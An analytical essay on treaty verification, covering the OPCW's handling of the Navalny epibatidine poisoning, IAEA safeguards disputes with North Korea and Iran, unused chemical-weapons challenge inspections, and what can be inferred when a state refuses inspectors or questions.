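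On 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from Navalny's remains showed he had died of epibatidine poisoning. Epibatidine is a toxin from a frog native to South and Central America. Chemists have made it in laboratories since the 1990s, when they hoped to develop painkillers from it. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes it as more toxic than VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents.

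Russia rejected the charge in a note dated 16 February. The next day Lenta.ru's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту с опровержением заявлений Запада об отравлении Навального* (2026), a Russian news report, quoted Russia's new representative at the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin. He argued that toxins, including epibatidine, come under the Biological Weapons Convention and that the OPCW therefore could not discuss them.

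The five governments made their request under paragraph 4 on 5 March. According to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026), the Council's chairperson forwarded it to Russia through the Director-General the same day. The session opened on 10 March. In *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Britain's representative, Rampling, demanded that Russia answer the questions "comprehensively". The Czech Republic (2026) supported the request and argued that there was no plausible innocent explanation for the toxin's presence.

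Russia answered on 13 March, two days early and on the last day of the session. The Council decided that day to "remain seized of the matter", keeping the case open. The OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026), the note that carried the answer to Council members, is also dated 13 March but gives 19 March as its distribution date. Delegations therefore had little or no chance to debate the reply before they left, and the next regular session was almost four months away. The accusers were partly responsible, because they had submitted their request five days before the session, so Russia's ten-day deadline fell after the session ended.

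France sent the OPCW a further note on 4 May, referring to both the request and the Russian answer. The OPCW circulated it to the Council the next day (*Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026). France sent the note on the sixtieth day after the request, the last day before the five could ask for a special session of the Conference on the ground that their doubt remained unresolved. The timing may be a coincidence, but it suggests that France was keeping that option open.

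When the Council met again from 7 to 10 July, the two sides still disagreed about whether Russia had cooperated. According to RIA Novosti's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026), Tarabrin denied that Russia was unwilling to cooperate and said it gave all its clarifications on time. Britain had also acted outside the procedure by then, imposing sanctions on 6 July on seven people and two organisations that it held responsible for developing Novichok agents and epibatidine.

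By October, Britain's attention seemed to have moved elsewhere. The British foreign ministry's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* repeated that Russia had "highly likely" used epibatidine. It also supported a new network of laboratories to analyse biological toxins, which would help in a future case. But it did not mention the unanswered questions, a group of experts or a special session.

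### How good were Russia's arguments?

Tarabrin's claim that the OPCW had no authority over the toxin was weak. Fernando Arias, the Director-General at the time, had already answered it in a letter to the five governments on 2 March. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxic properties, whatever its origin. Its list of the most dangerous chemicals includes ricin and saxitoxin, which also come from living things. Arias added that the Biological Weapons Convention could also apply. Russia's argument would have moved the dispute to that treaty, which sets no deadline for an answer.

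Tarabrin had a better point about the samples. In 2020 the OPCW collected its own, but the 2026 conclusion rested on national analyses of material from Navalny's remains. According to *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, he complained that the five governments had not explained where and how they got the samples or how the samples reached Western laboratories. These are fair questions. The governments may be protecting whoever took the samples out of Russia, but until they explain, other states have to take part of the case on trust.

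Tarabrin also suggested that someone in the West had added synthetic epibatidine to the samples. The only evidence the report gives for this is how long the material had spent abroad. In TASS's *Kiev's use of chemicals, West's anti-Russian campaign*, he described the accusation as a distraction from Russian intelligence claims that Britain and France planned to give Ukraine nuclear weapons. Even if the accusation were a distraction, that would not explain how Navalny died.

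Russia could have supplied information without first seeing the Western evidence. Navalny died in its custody, and its officials had access to his body first. They said he felt unwell after a walk and lost consciousness, and an official inquiry reportedly pointed to a possible blood clot. Detailed autopsy results, prison medical records or tissue for the OPCW to test would have been directly relevant to the doubt.

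The accusers' claim that only Russia had the means, motive and opportunity is strongest on opportunity, because he was in a Russian prison. It is weaker on means. Radio Svoboda's *Британія запровадила санкції проти російських розробників хімічних отрут* reports that a Russian state chemical institute published an article in 2013 on making epibatidine. The article shows that Russian chemists could produce it, but so could chemists elsewhere.

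### Deadlines in other agreements

Other agreements set time limits of one day to four weeks and differ more in what can happen afterwards. The Vienna Document of 2011 is a set of measures agreed in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) to reduce the risk of war by making military activity more open. It binds states politically but not legally. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines. The International Health Regulations of 2005 require states to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO).

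| Agreement | Who asks | Time to answer | What can follow if the answer is missing or inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IX, paragraph 4 | Any party, through the Executive Council | 10 days | Further clarification, a group of experts, a special Council session and, after 60 days, a special session of all parties |
| Vienna Document, paragraph 16 | Any participating state concerned about unusual military activity | 48 hours | A meeting with the state concerned, or with all participating states, within a further 48 hours |
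| Mine Ban Convention, Article 8 | One or more parties, through the UN Secretary-General | 28 days | The next meeting of the parties, or a special one if a third of them agree; the meeting can send a fact-finding mission |
| International Health Regulations, Article 10 | WHO | 24 hours for a first reply and the available information | WHO offers to help assess the event; if the state declines, WHO can share what it knows with other states where the risk justifies it |

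Ukraine used the Vienna Document twice while Russian forces were gathering near its borders. In April 2021 it asked Russia to explain the build-up, then called a meeting for 10 April, which Russia did not attend. Russian officials said publicly that troops moving within their own country threatened nobody. Ukraine asked again on 11 February 2022. Two days later its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, announced that Russia had not answered within the 48-hour deadline and requested a meeting within the next 48 hours. Russia invaded on 24 February.

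The deadline produced an undeniable refusal within two days, while other governments still had time to react. Ukraine could not have obtained one so quickly under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But after the refusal, the Vienna Document provided only for more meetings, which a government preparing an invasion had little reason to fear.

The Mine Ban Convention gives the requested party much longer to reply and then allows a stronger response. Under Article 8, the requesting party can take the matter to the other parties if it receives no answer within 28 days or finds the answer unsatisfactory, so an empty reply on the last day does not prevent this step. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a majority of those present and voting can decide to send a fact-finding mission. The requested party cannot block that decision by objecting, whereas under the Biological Weapons Convention its objection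 could block a finding at a consultative meeting.

Under the health regulations, the request comes from WHO, which can act on unofficial reports without a government making an accusation. Because the request does not imply wrongdoing, it is easier to make and perhaps easier to answer. Answers can still be late. According to WHO's published chronology, it asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. The regulations do not punish a late answer. Their main sanction is that WHO can share its information with other states. This does not require the requested party's cooperation, but it is limited by how much WHO already knows.

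*Article XI Dispute Resolution*, part of the draft AI treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives parties five days to answer a clarification request, instead of the ten allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Who decides whether an answer is good enough?

Russia replied within two days in 2021, so a shorter deadline would not have helped. It met the deadline in both Navalny exchanges, and its officials cited this as proof of cooperation. The European Union judged the replies by their content. In *Statement of the European Union*, Attas (2026) told the Council that the world was still waiting for a credible response on the 2020 poisoning. He also complained that Russia had given no plausible explanation, under paragraphs 2 and 3, of its reported use of riot-control agents in Ukraine.

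The Convention's wording leaves room for this disagreement. Paragraph 2 requires the information to be sufficient, but paragraph 4, the more formal route, requires only that the requested party provide "the clarification" within ten days. One can argue that a reply which clarifies nothing does not meet that requirement. A government that wants to evade the question will argue that any reply on the subject does, and the article gives nobody the job of settling the matter at that stage.

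In practice the requesting party is the first to judge whether a reply is adequate, and it can ask for more without persuading anyone else. This helps protect it from evasive replies, but its judgment doesn't bind anyone else. A requesting party that already believes the other party is in violation will probably find any denial inadequate, so third countries have reason to discount its judgment.

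The Council could make a more credible judgement, and the requested party would find it hard to block. In March 2026 Russia attended only as an observer, without a vote. It has since failed to regain a seat. Interfax-Ukraine's *Росія вчетверте поспіль не отримала місце у Виконавчій раді* reports that this was its fourth consecutive defeat, and that it received 46 votes, while Estonia received 111 and Poland 117. But the Council needs two-thirds of all its members to decide a matter of substance, and many governments would rather keep a case open than take sides.

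The Council handled Sudan in much the same way. In 2025 Mauritania, Chad and Benin asked for clarification under paragraph 4, amid allegations that chemical weapons had been used in Sudan's civil war. Sudan replied, and in July the Council noted the requests and replies. It later decided to keep the matter under consideration. In March 2026 Arias told the Council that his staff had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further work and could not act on their own initiative. Britain was still calling on Sudan in October to complete its national investigation and share the findings. Sudan is not a permanent member of the Security Council, so Russia's power cannot be the whole reason these exchanges stall.

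The Council can set a deadline with consequences. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* explains that Syria lost its voting rights in 2021 after it failed to carry out, within 90 days, measures that the Council had ordered. But the Council had specified what Syria must declare, and it acted after OPCW investigators had found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. A clarification request usually comes much earlier, when the facts are still in dispute and nobody has defined what a full answer would contain.

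It would help to separate whether Russia poisoned Navalny, a grave question on which governments may divide for political reasons, from whether it answered each of four written questions. The second is much simpler to judge, and a technical body could report on it without accusing anyone of using a weapon. The group of experts in paragraph 4(e) could already do something like this, since its task is to examine the available information and report the facts. It might list which questions the requested party had answered, which it had declined, and what reason it gave for each. However, the group meets only if the Council asks for it.

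Making that step automatic would remove the Council's power to leave a case unresolved, but it would also help governments that ask questions in bad faith. Russia's counter-request of 2021 took two days to send and obliged four governments to answer. If every such request led to an expert review, a state under suspicion could occupy its accusers and the OPCW's staff by requesting reviews itself. The Mine Ban Convention limits this risk by requiring a requesting party to include all appropriate information and to refrain from unfounded requests. A similar test could apply before the experts begin work, although someone would then have to judge whether both the question and the answer were adequate.

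## Refusing inspectors, and the finding that compliance cannot be verified

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave nobody the job of deciding whether Russia had answered the questions about Navalny, but nuclear safeguards do assign that job. IAEA inspectors compare a state's declarations with what they can count and measure, and the agency's 35-member Board of Governors decides how to respond. The Board can act even when the inspectors report only that they cannot tell whether the state is complying.

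### The rule in paragraph 19

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Nearly all these agreements follow a model text, INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA published in 1972. The state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors check the accounts by counting, weighing and sampling, and use seals and cameras to confirm that nobody has moved material between visits. They are trying to detect diversion, the removal of material from peaceful use to make nuclear weapons.

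Paragraph 19 applies when the inspectors cannot finish that work. The IAEA's Director General reports the relevant information to the Board. If the Board finds that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", it may report the state to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly without having to show that any material is missing.

Without this rule, a state that had taken uranium for a bomb could keep the Board from reporting it by refusing to admit inspectors, the only people able to prove it. The drafters also recognised that an innocent state may be unable to prove that it has taken nothing, for example because it has lost its records. Paragraph 19 therefore requires the Board to consider how much assurance the inspections have already provided, and to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board.

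Paragraph 18 of the model agreement also matters in the cases below, as does Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute (its founding treaty), which deals with breaches of safeguards agreements.

| Provision | What the Board finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 18 | Verification urgently requires some action by the state | The Board can call on the state to act without delay, even during a legal dispute |
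| INFCIRC/153, paragraph 19 | The IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion | The Board may report the state to IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly |
| Statute, Article XII.C | The state has not complied with its safeguards obligations | The Board must call for a remedy and must report the non-compliance; if the state does not put matters right within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off nuclear assistance and ask for materials and equipment back |

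The Board may make a report under paragraph 19 and must make one under Article XII.C, although the Statute sets no deadline. The Board decides these matters by a simple majority of the members present and voting, and no member has a veto. The accused state cannot delay a paragraph 19 finding by demanding arbitration, because the model agreement excludes such findings from arbitration.

### Special inspections

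On a routine inspection, IAEA staff visit agreed points in declared facilities. Paragraph 73 also allows special inspections when the information a state provides, including its explanations, is inadequate. Special inspections can involve extra visits to a known facility or access to a place the state never declared.

Under paragraph 77, the agency and the state must consult at once before an inspection, and the agency needs the state's agreement for access to additional places. If they disagree, the dispute can go to arbitration, which could take many months. The Board can avoid that delay by declaring the inspection essential and urgent under paragraph 18. If the state still refuses, the Board can make a finding under paragraph 19 or Article XII.C.

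The Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections in February 1992, after inspectors in Iraq had uncovered a weapons programme that routine safeguards had missed. Romania invited one that year to clarify secret work by its former communist government. North Korea was the first state to refuse one.

### North Korea, 1992–94

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In May it declared about 90 grams of plutonium. It said technicians had separated the plutonium in 1990, in a single experiment with damaged fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon.

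Inspectors took samples and found two problems with that account. First, the samples pointed to plutonium separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, and chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. Second, the mixture of isotopes in the plutonium did not match the mixture in waste that should have come from the same batch. North Korea had evidently separated plutonium more often than it admitted, but inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the undeclared amount was a few grams or several kilograms.

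The rest of the waste might have shown it. American satellites had photographed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores and that North Korea had apparently tried to disguise. North Korea said they were military sites with no nuclear purpose. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, and North Korea refused. The Board looked at the satellite photographs in a closed session and on 25 February called on North Korea to admit the inspectors within a month.

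North Korea objected that the IAEA was relying on intelligence from the United States, with which it was formally still at war, and that inspections would open its military sites to an enemy. On 12 March it gave the three months' notice required to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. The vote was 28 to 2, with China and Libya against and four abstentions. The case went to the Security Council 51 days after Blix's request.

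In Resolution 825 of 11 May 1993, the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its safeguards obligations, but imposed no sanctions. China and Pakistan abstained. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

North Korea still kept inspectors away from the waste sites. In the spring of 1994 it also began unloading fuel from the Yongbyon reactor without letting them select rods for later measurement. Those rods could have shown how long the fuel had been in the reactor, and therefore whether North Korea had replaced an earlier load and taken plutonium from it. By early June Blix reported that inspectors could no longer use the rods to find this out. The IAEA Board suspended most technical assistance on 10 June, and North Korea left the agency three days later.

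The United States and North Korea ended the crisis with the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze the reactor and the separation plant under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two modern power reactors. It did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its 1992 declaration until much of the construction of the new reactors was complete, just before delivery of their main nuclear parts. The project never reached that stage, and the inspectors never got into the two sites. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006.

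For eight years, the freeze stopped North Korea from separating the plutonium in the fuel it had just unloaded, which was enough for about five bombs, though critics can reasonably say that North Korea was rewarded for its refusal. The paragraph 19 process was quick and relied on good physical evidence, but it could not get inspectors into the sites, and the bargain that followed left the original question unanswered.

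The IAEA does not appear to have formally demanded a special inspection since. One reason is that many states have accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement from 1997 that gives inspectors wider access without the accusation that a special inspection implies. In 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance without a special inspection, over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier.

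### Iran: from the June 2025 finding to the September 2026 referral

In Iran, inspectors found uranium traces at sites the country had never declared as nuclear. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), Western officials suspect the traces could be evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003. Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons. On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's repeated failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time amounted to non-compliance. It postponed the compulsory report to the UN Security Council to leave time for diplomacy.

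That day Iran declared a further enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the same day. The United States struck three facilities on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June. According to a Persian version of the IAEA's November 2026 report, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, the agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided at the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran cited the agency's failure to condemn the attacks and concerns about safety, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Rafael Grossi,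 the Director General, answered that no circumstances allow a state to suspend safeguards.

On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an arrangement in Cairo on how inspections and notifications would work at all declared facilities, including the damaged ones. In a 19 November statement (IAEA, 2025), Grossi told the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but they had still not entered the bombed ones.

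The next day the Board demanded information on Iran's enriched uranium and damaged sites, all of which Iran was already obliged to provide. The vote was 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions, and JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025) lists Russia, China and Niger as the opponents. Iran responded by cancelling the Cairo arrangement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Araghchi said the United States, Britain, France and Germany had "killed" it (Iran Daily, *Tehran decries IAEA's 'illegal' resolution, vows countermeasures*). The inspectors lost the only agreed procedure for entering the bombed sites, though Iran had not opened them in the ten weeks the arrangement lasted.

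On 29 January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran in a letter that without information and access it would be unable to rule out diversion. Iran replied on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally inapplicable and impossible in practice. The agency also saw regular vehicle traffic in commercial satellite images of the entrances to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. It asked to go in, and Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA halted its inspections a second time.

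In June the Board voted 21 to 3, with ten abstentions, to adopt a stronger text, which is reproduced in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of United Nations* (2026). The Board repeated the finding of non-compliance and, citing Article 19 of Iran's agreement, stated that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It called access "essential and urgent", the wording of paragraph 18. A week later the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran's enriched uranium might be diluted on site with IAEA supervision, but President Trump declared the memorandum finished on 8 July. Iran then kept inspectors out of its research reactor and laboratories in Tehran as well.

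The Board finally voted to refer Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger again voted against, and one member could not vote because it had not paid its dues. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the Board asked Grossi to report the new resolution and the earlier ones to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It was the first such report on Iran in twenty years. Iran's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, pointed out that about a third of the Board had withheld support, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Under the OPCW Executive Council's two-thirds rule, the resolution would have needed 24 votes and failed by one.

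In the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four Western governments sponsoring the vote told the Board that the Statute required it to report non-compliance and that it had put this off at every meeting for more than a year. So the Board referred Iran under Article XII.C for its failure to cooperate and did not rely on paragraph 19 alone. This weakens one of Iran's main defences, Baghaei's claim that what others called non-compliance was a result of the American and Israeli attacks. The Board made its original finding the day before the first attack, and the finding concerned questions that Iran had left unanswered for years.

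### Would inspections help an attacker?

Iran's defence is stronger on the sites bombed since then. In a November 2026 note published by the Young Journalists Club, an Iranian news agency, Iran's mission in Vienna argued that the United States sits on the Board and would inevitably learn whatever Iran told the IAEA. It said there was no firm guarantee that the United States would not use the information for further attacks. The mission also complained about a $20 million American reward for information on Iran's nuclear programme. According to the Tehran newspaper Kayhan, the mission had accused the IAEA in an earlier note of revealing confidential details about where Iran kept its stocks.

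The fear is reasonable. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* points out that both campaigns followed IAEA findings. That does not show that anyone chose targets from inspectors' data, since the attackers had their own satellites and intelligence services. But a list of surviving centrifuges, or the exact location of the Isfahan plant, would be useful to someone planning a third campaign.

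Iran's legal argument has changed over time. Its mission says the safeguards agreement contains no rules for wartime. It cites the negotiating record of the model agreement, in which, on Iran's reading, the drafters accepted that war could stop inspections in practice even while the agreement stayed in force. It adds that the IAEA withdrew its inspectors because of the danger and so cannot expect Iran to carry on as usual. Iran claims a legal right to suspend safeguards but says it has never used that right and has only postponed normal implementation because implementation is impossible. It also denies that the July 2025 law, which suspended cooperation with the IAEA, was ever its basis for not meeting its obligations.

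The IAEA accepts part of this argument. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the agency has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. Grossi has promised to consider Iran's legitimate concerns about safety and security, and he told the Security Council in October that a revised Cairo arrangement might help. In a letter of 12 November, he assured Iran that inspectors would try to protect confidential information. But he still rejects any right to suspend safeguards.

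The Western governments are less accommodating. In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they cited the IAEA's view that there was "no current technical or nuclear safety reason" to keep inspectors out. That may show that inspectors could safely enter a damaged plant, but Iran is worried about what happens after they report. The United States, which joined the statement, was in no position to dismiss that worry, since it was one of the two states that had bombed the plants. Grossi's promise of confidentiality does not fully address the worry either, because Board members, including the United States, receive his reports.

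Iran's security argument, however, justifies only part of its refusal. Iran has not explained old uranium traces, though an explanation would be of little use to someone planning an attack. Some inspections are also possible despite the threat. In November 2025, Iran's ambassador told the Board that inspections of undamaged sites were continuing under a procedure agreed with the agency to protect Iran's security (Najafi, 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). Inspectors were also at the Bushehr power station in September 2026, though it runs on Russian fuel and is probably the site where they could learn the least of military value.

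Iran could offer more information without publicly identifying sites that could be attacked. For example, it could give the IAEA an estimate of how much uranium survived before saying where it is, or negotiate which details Grossi passes to the Board. Instead, it has set a condition that nobody can be certain of meeting. It will help with verification once all threats and hostilities have ended fully and permanently, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran raps IAEA over safeguards expectations amid aggression*.

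### "Unable to verify" and "diverted"

The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 concerns 440.9 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which inspectors last accounted for in June 2025. That level is a short technical step from the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons, and if Iran enriched the material further, it would be enough for ten weapons by an IAEA yardstick. The agency normally checks such material every month, according to the Russian news outlet The Insider, so inspectors have missed about seventeen checks. They also cannot locate 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, and they do not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

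The IAEA's statement that it cannot rule out diversion is not a finding that Iran has diverted anything. The bombs may have destroyed or buried some of the uranium, or Iran may have left it in the tunnels, moved it out of reach of another attack, or taken some for a weapon. The statement is consistent with all of these possibilities, so a government that accuses Iran of diversion needs other evidence. Grossi said in June 2026 that there was a "widespread impression" that the stockpile had not moved (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*), and the IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. The traffic at the tunnel entrances shows why this impression cannot replace a measurement.

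The question may become harder to settle as time passes. Inspectors normally rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from seals, cameras and repeated measurements. Grossi reported that the agency had lost this continuity for Iran's highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. If inspectors return, they will have to measure everything again. If they find less than 440.9 kilograms, Iran could attribute the difference to the bombing, an innocent explanation that North Korea never had for its extra plutonium, and the inspectors might be unable to disprove it.

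Grossi was still asking for "gradual, technical steps" when he addressed the Board on 18 November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Six days earlier, Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, had urged the government to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If Iran left, its safeguards agreement would also end, and the Board could not make a paragraph 19 finding about anything Iran did afterwards. A rule that penalises refusal therefore works only while the state prefers to remain in the treaty. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal within five weeks of the request for a special inspection.

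### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention does not require the inspected party's agreement, though that party receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours, which requires a three-quarters majority, or 31 of 41 votes.

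Inaction has opposite effects under the two treaties. The IAEA needs a state's agreement before a special inspection of an undeclared place, and if the state refuses, the Board needs a majority for any stronger step. In the OPCW, a state that wants to prevent an inspection must quickly gather the votes to block it. The request to inspect North Korea would almost certainly have survived such a vote, since only two Board members opposed the finding against North Korea.

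A favourable voting rule does not guarantee that inspectors get in, however. The requested party can also lawfully delay them. It can negotiate over the site's boundary and managed access inside it, and it has up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country before it must provide access within the boundary. That is ample time to remove a few flasks or documents, though probably not to dismantle a production plant without leaving traces.

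No party has requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997, even though the United States has publicly accused several parties, including Russia and Iran, of breaching it. Governments do not usually explain why they have not requested one, but the procedure suggests several reasons.

The accuser takes a considerable risk by requesting an inspection. The information it must supply with its request may expose a spy or a method of surveillance. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the evidence has been moved, the inspected party can present the result as proof of innocence and accuse the accuser of abusing the procedure. An accuser with valuable secrets must also expect a request to inspect it in return.

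Governments have also had less risky alternatives to a challenge inspection. Britain in 2018 and Germany in 2020 invited OPCW experts to confirm their findings about Novichok poisonings on their own soil. OPCW teams investigated chemical attacks in Syria under separate mandates. A challenge inspection is most useful for a hidden plant or stockpile, but an accuser seldom knows exactly where to send the team. In the Navalny case, for example, the accusers could not tell from the samples which Russian building to inspect.

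Each year without a request makes the first one look more drastic. A state that used the procedure now would be making a grave accusation, even if the drafters had wanted something closer to an ordinary check. The procedure may still deter violations without being used, as its supporters can argue, because no party can be sure it will keep inspectors out of a hidden plant. But it probably deters less when governments are visibly reluctant to use it, and the record offers no way to measure how much deterrent effect remains.

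Much of the reluctance arises because only a government can request a challenge inspection. OPCW staff cannot start one, however odd a declaration looks to them. In 1993, by contrast, the head of the IAEA asked to see the North Korean waste sites because his inspectors' samples contradicted the country's declaration. The United States supplied the photographs but did not have to make the request in its own name.

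## What may be inferred from a refusal

When a state turns inspectors away or leaves a question unanswered, other governments have to decide what the refusal implies before they decide how to respond. The IAEA's Board does not have to infer that the state is hiding something, because under paragraph 19 it only has to find that the agency cannot verify compliance. A government that accuses the state of a hidden breach goes further and draws an adverse inference, reasoning that a state with nothing to hide would have cooperated. Whether that inference is justified depends on assumptions that accusers seldom state.

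### The argument from silence

Historians speak of an "argument from silence" when someone reasons from the absence of a record that ought to exist. In a treaty dispute it runs as follows:

1. The requested party holds the data.
2. If it were complying with the treaty, the data would clear it.
3. It has no other good reason to withhold them.
4. Therefore it is probably in breach.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed when it is sound to infer bad news from silence. Suppose sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, and buyers know this. The seller with the best goods will provide proof. Buyers will then assume that every silent seller has something worse, so the second-best seller will provide proof too, and so on until only the worst has no reason to do so. Buyers can therefore treat silence as a sign of bad goods. The inference fails if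 some sellers have no proof or if providing it is costly, and states are often in one of those positions.

The requested party may not have the data. Officials may have lost or destroyed the records or never kept any, or a private company may hold them. If a treaty obliges its parties to keep particular records, this part of the argument becomes much stronger, because a state without them has broken that obligation in any case.

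An innocent state may refuse to provide data because even complete data might not clear it. Inspectors who find one building empty learn nothing about another whose address they do not know. The government may also expect its accuser to reject whatever it says, or to seize on some oddity and demand more. And some data would embarrass a state without proving a breach. A refusal is therefore good evidence that the data would look bad, but much weaker evidence that the state has broken the treaty.

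The weakest assumption is usually that the state has no other good reason to refuse. A government may want to protect secrets, or it may refuse on principle because it thinks the request is unlawful and does not want to set a precedent. Its officials may also be covering up an old lie, or be too frightened of their leader to report the truth. The accuser can test some of these reasons by offering a way around them, such as managed access when the concern is secrecy.

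### How far a refusal changes the probability

What can be inferred from a refusal also depends on how likely a breach seemed beforehand. Suppose other governments put the chance of a breach at 20 per cent, based on everything else they know, and violators refuse 90 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, there would be 800 compliant states and 200 violators, of whom 180 would refuse. The table shows the result for different rates of refusal among the compliant states.

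| Share of compliant states that refuse | Compliant states refusing | Violators refusing | Chance that a state that refuses is in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 180 | 82% |
| 30% | 240 | 180 | 43% |
| 60% | 480 | 180 | 27% |

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The odds of a breach after a refusal are the odds before it, here 1 to 4, multiplied by the ratio of the two refusal rates, which is 18, 3 or 1.5 depending on the row. If compliant states refuse 60 per cent of the time, a refusal is still evidence of a breach, but the refusing state is nearly three times as likely to be compliant as to be in breach.

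Nobody has measured these rates for any treaty, so the figures only illustrate the reasoning. In this example, the refusal rate of compliant states affects the result more than that of violators. If only 60 per cent of violators refused, perhaps because the rest gave false answers as the Soviet Union did over Sverdlovsk, the top figure would fall from 82 to 75 per cent. If 30 per cent of compliant states refused instead of 5 per cent, it would fall from 82 to 43 per cent.

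The starting estimate matters as well. A government that already thought a breach 80 per cent likely would raise its estimate to 86 per cent after a refusal, even if compliant states refused 60 per cent of the time. It might cite the refusal as its reason for alarm, although it had been nearly as sure of a breach before.

Accusers can also count the same evidence more than once. A state that keeps inspectors out of ten bases for fear of espionage has one reason for all ten refusals, so the last nine add little to the first. Treating the ten as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would wrongly raise the probability of a violation from 20 to 94 per cent.

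If managed access cut the refusal rate of compliant states from 60 to 5 per cent and violators behaved as before, the chance that a refusing state was in breach would rise from 27 to 82 per cent. Violators would probably change their behaviour too, since some would hope to hide the evidence under the shrouds. If their refusal rate fell to 70 per cent and that of compliant states to 10 per cent, the chance would be 64 per cent, still more than twice the original figure, and the violators who let inspectors in would run some risk of discovery. However, compliant states will agree more often only if they believe that managed access protects their secrets.

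### Corfu Channel: missing evidence on both sides

The leading legal decision is *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, had to decide what it could infer from Albania's silence and from Britain's refusal to produce documents.

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers, the *Saumarez* and the *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu, and 44 men died. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 mines at the same place. Britain claimed that Albania had laid the mines or had colluded with Yugoslavia to lay them, but the judges found no adequate proof of either. Britain's remaining argument was that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

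Albania controlled the area, so British investigators could not freely look for direct proof. The Court held that such control does not by itself show that a state knew of an unlawful act or shift the burden of proof. But because of that control, the victim is allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. The Court added that other states may ask for an explanation, and that the state in control cannot evade the request by replying that it knows nothing.

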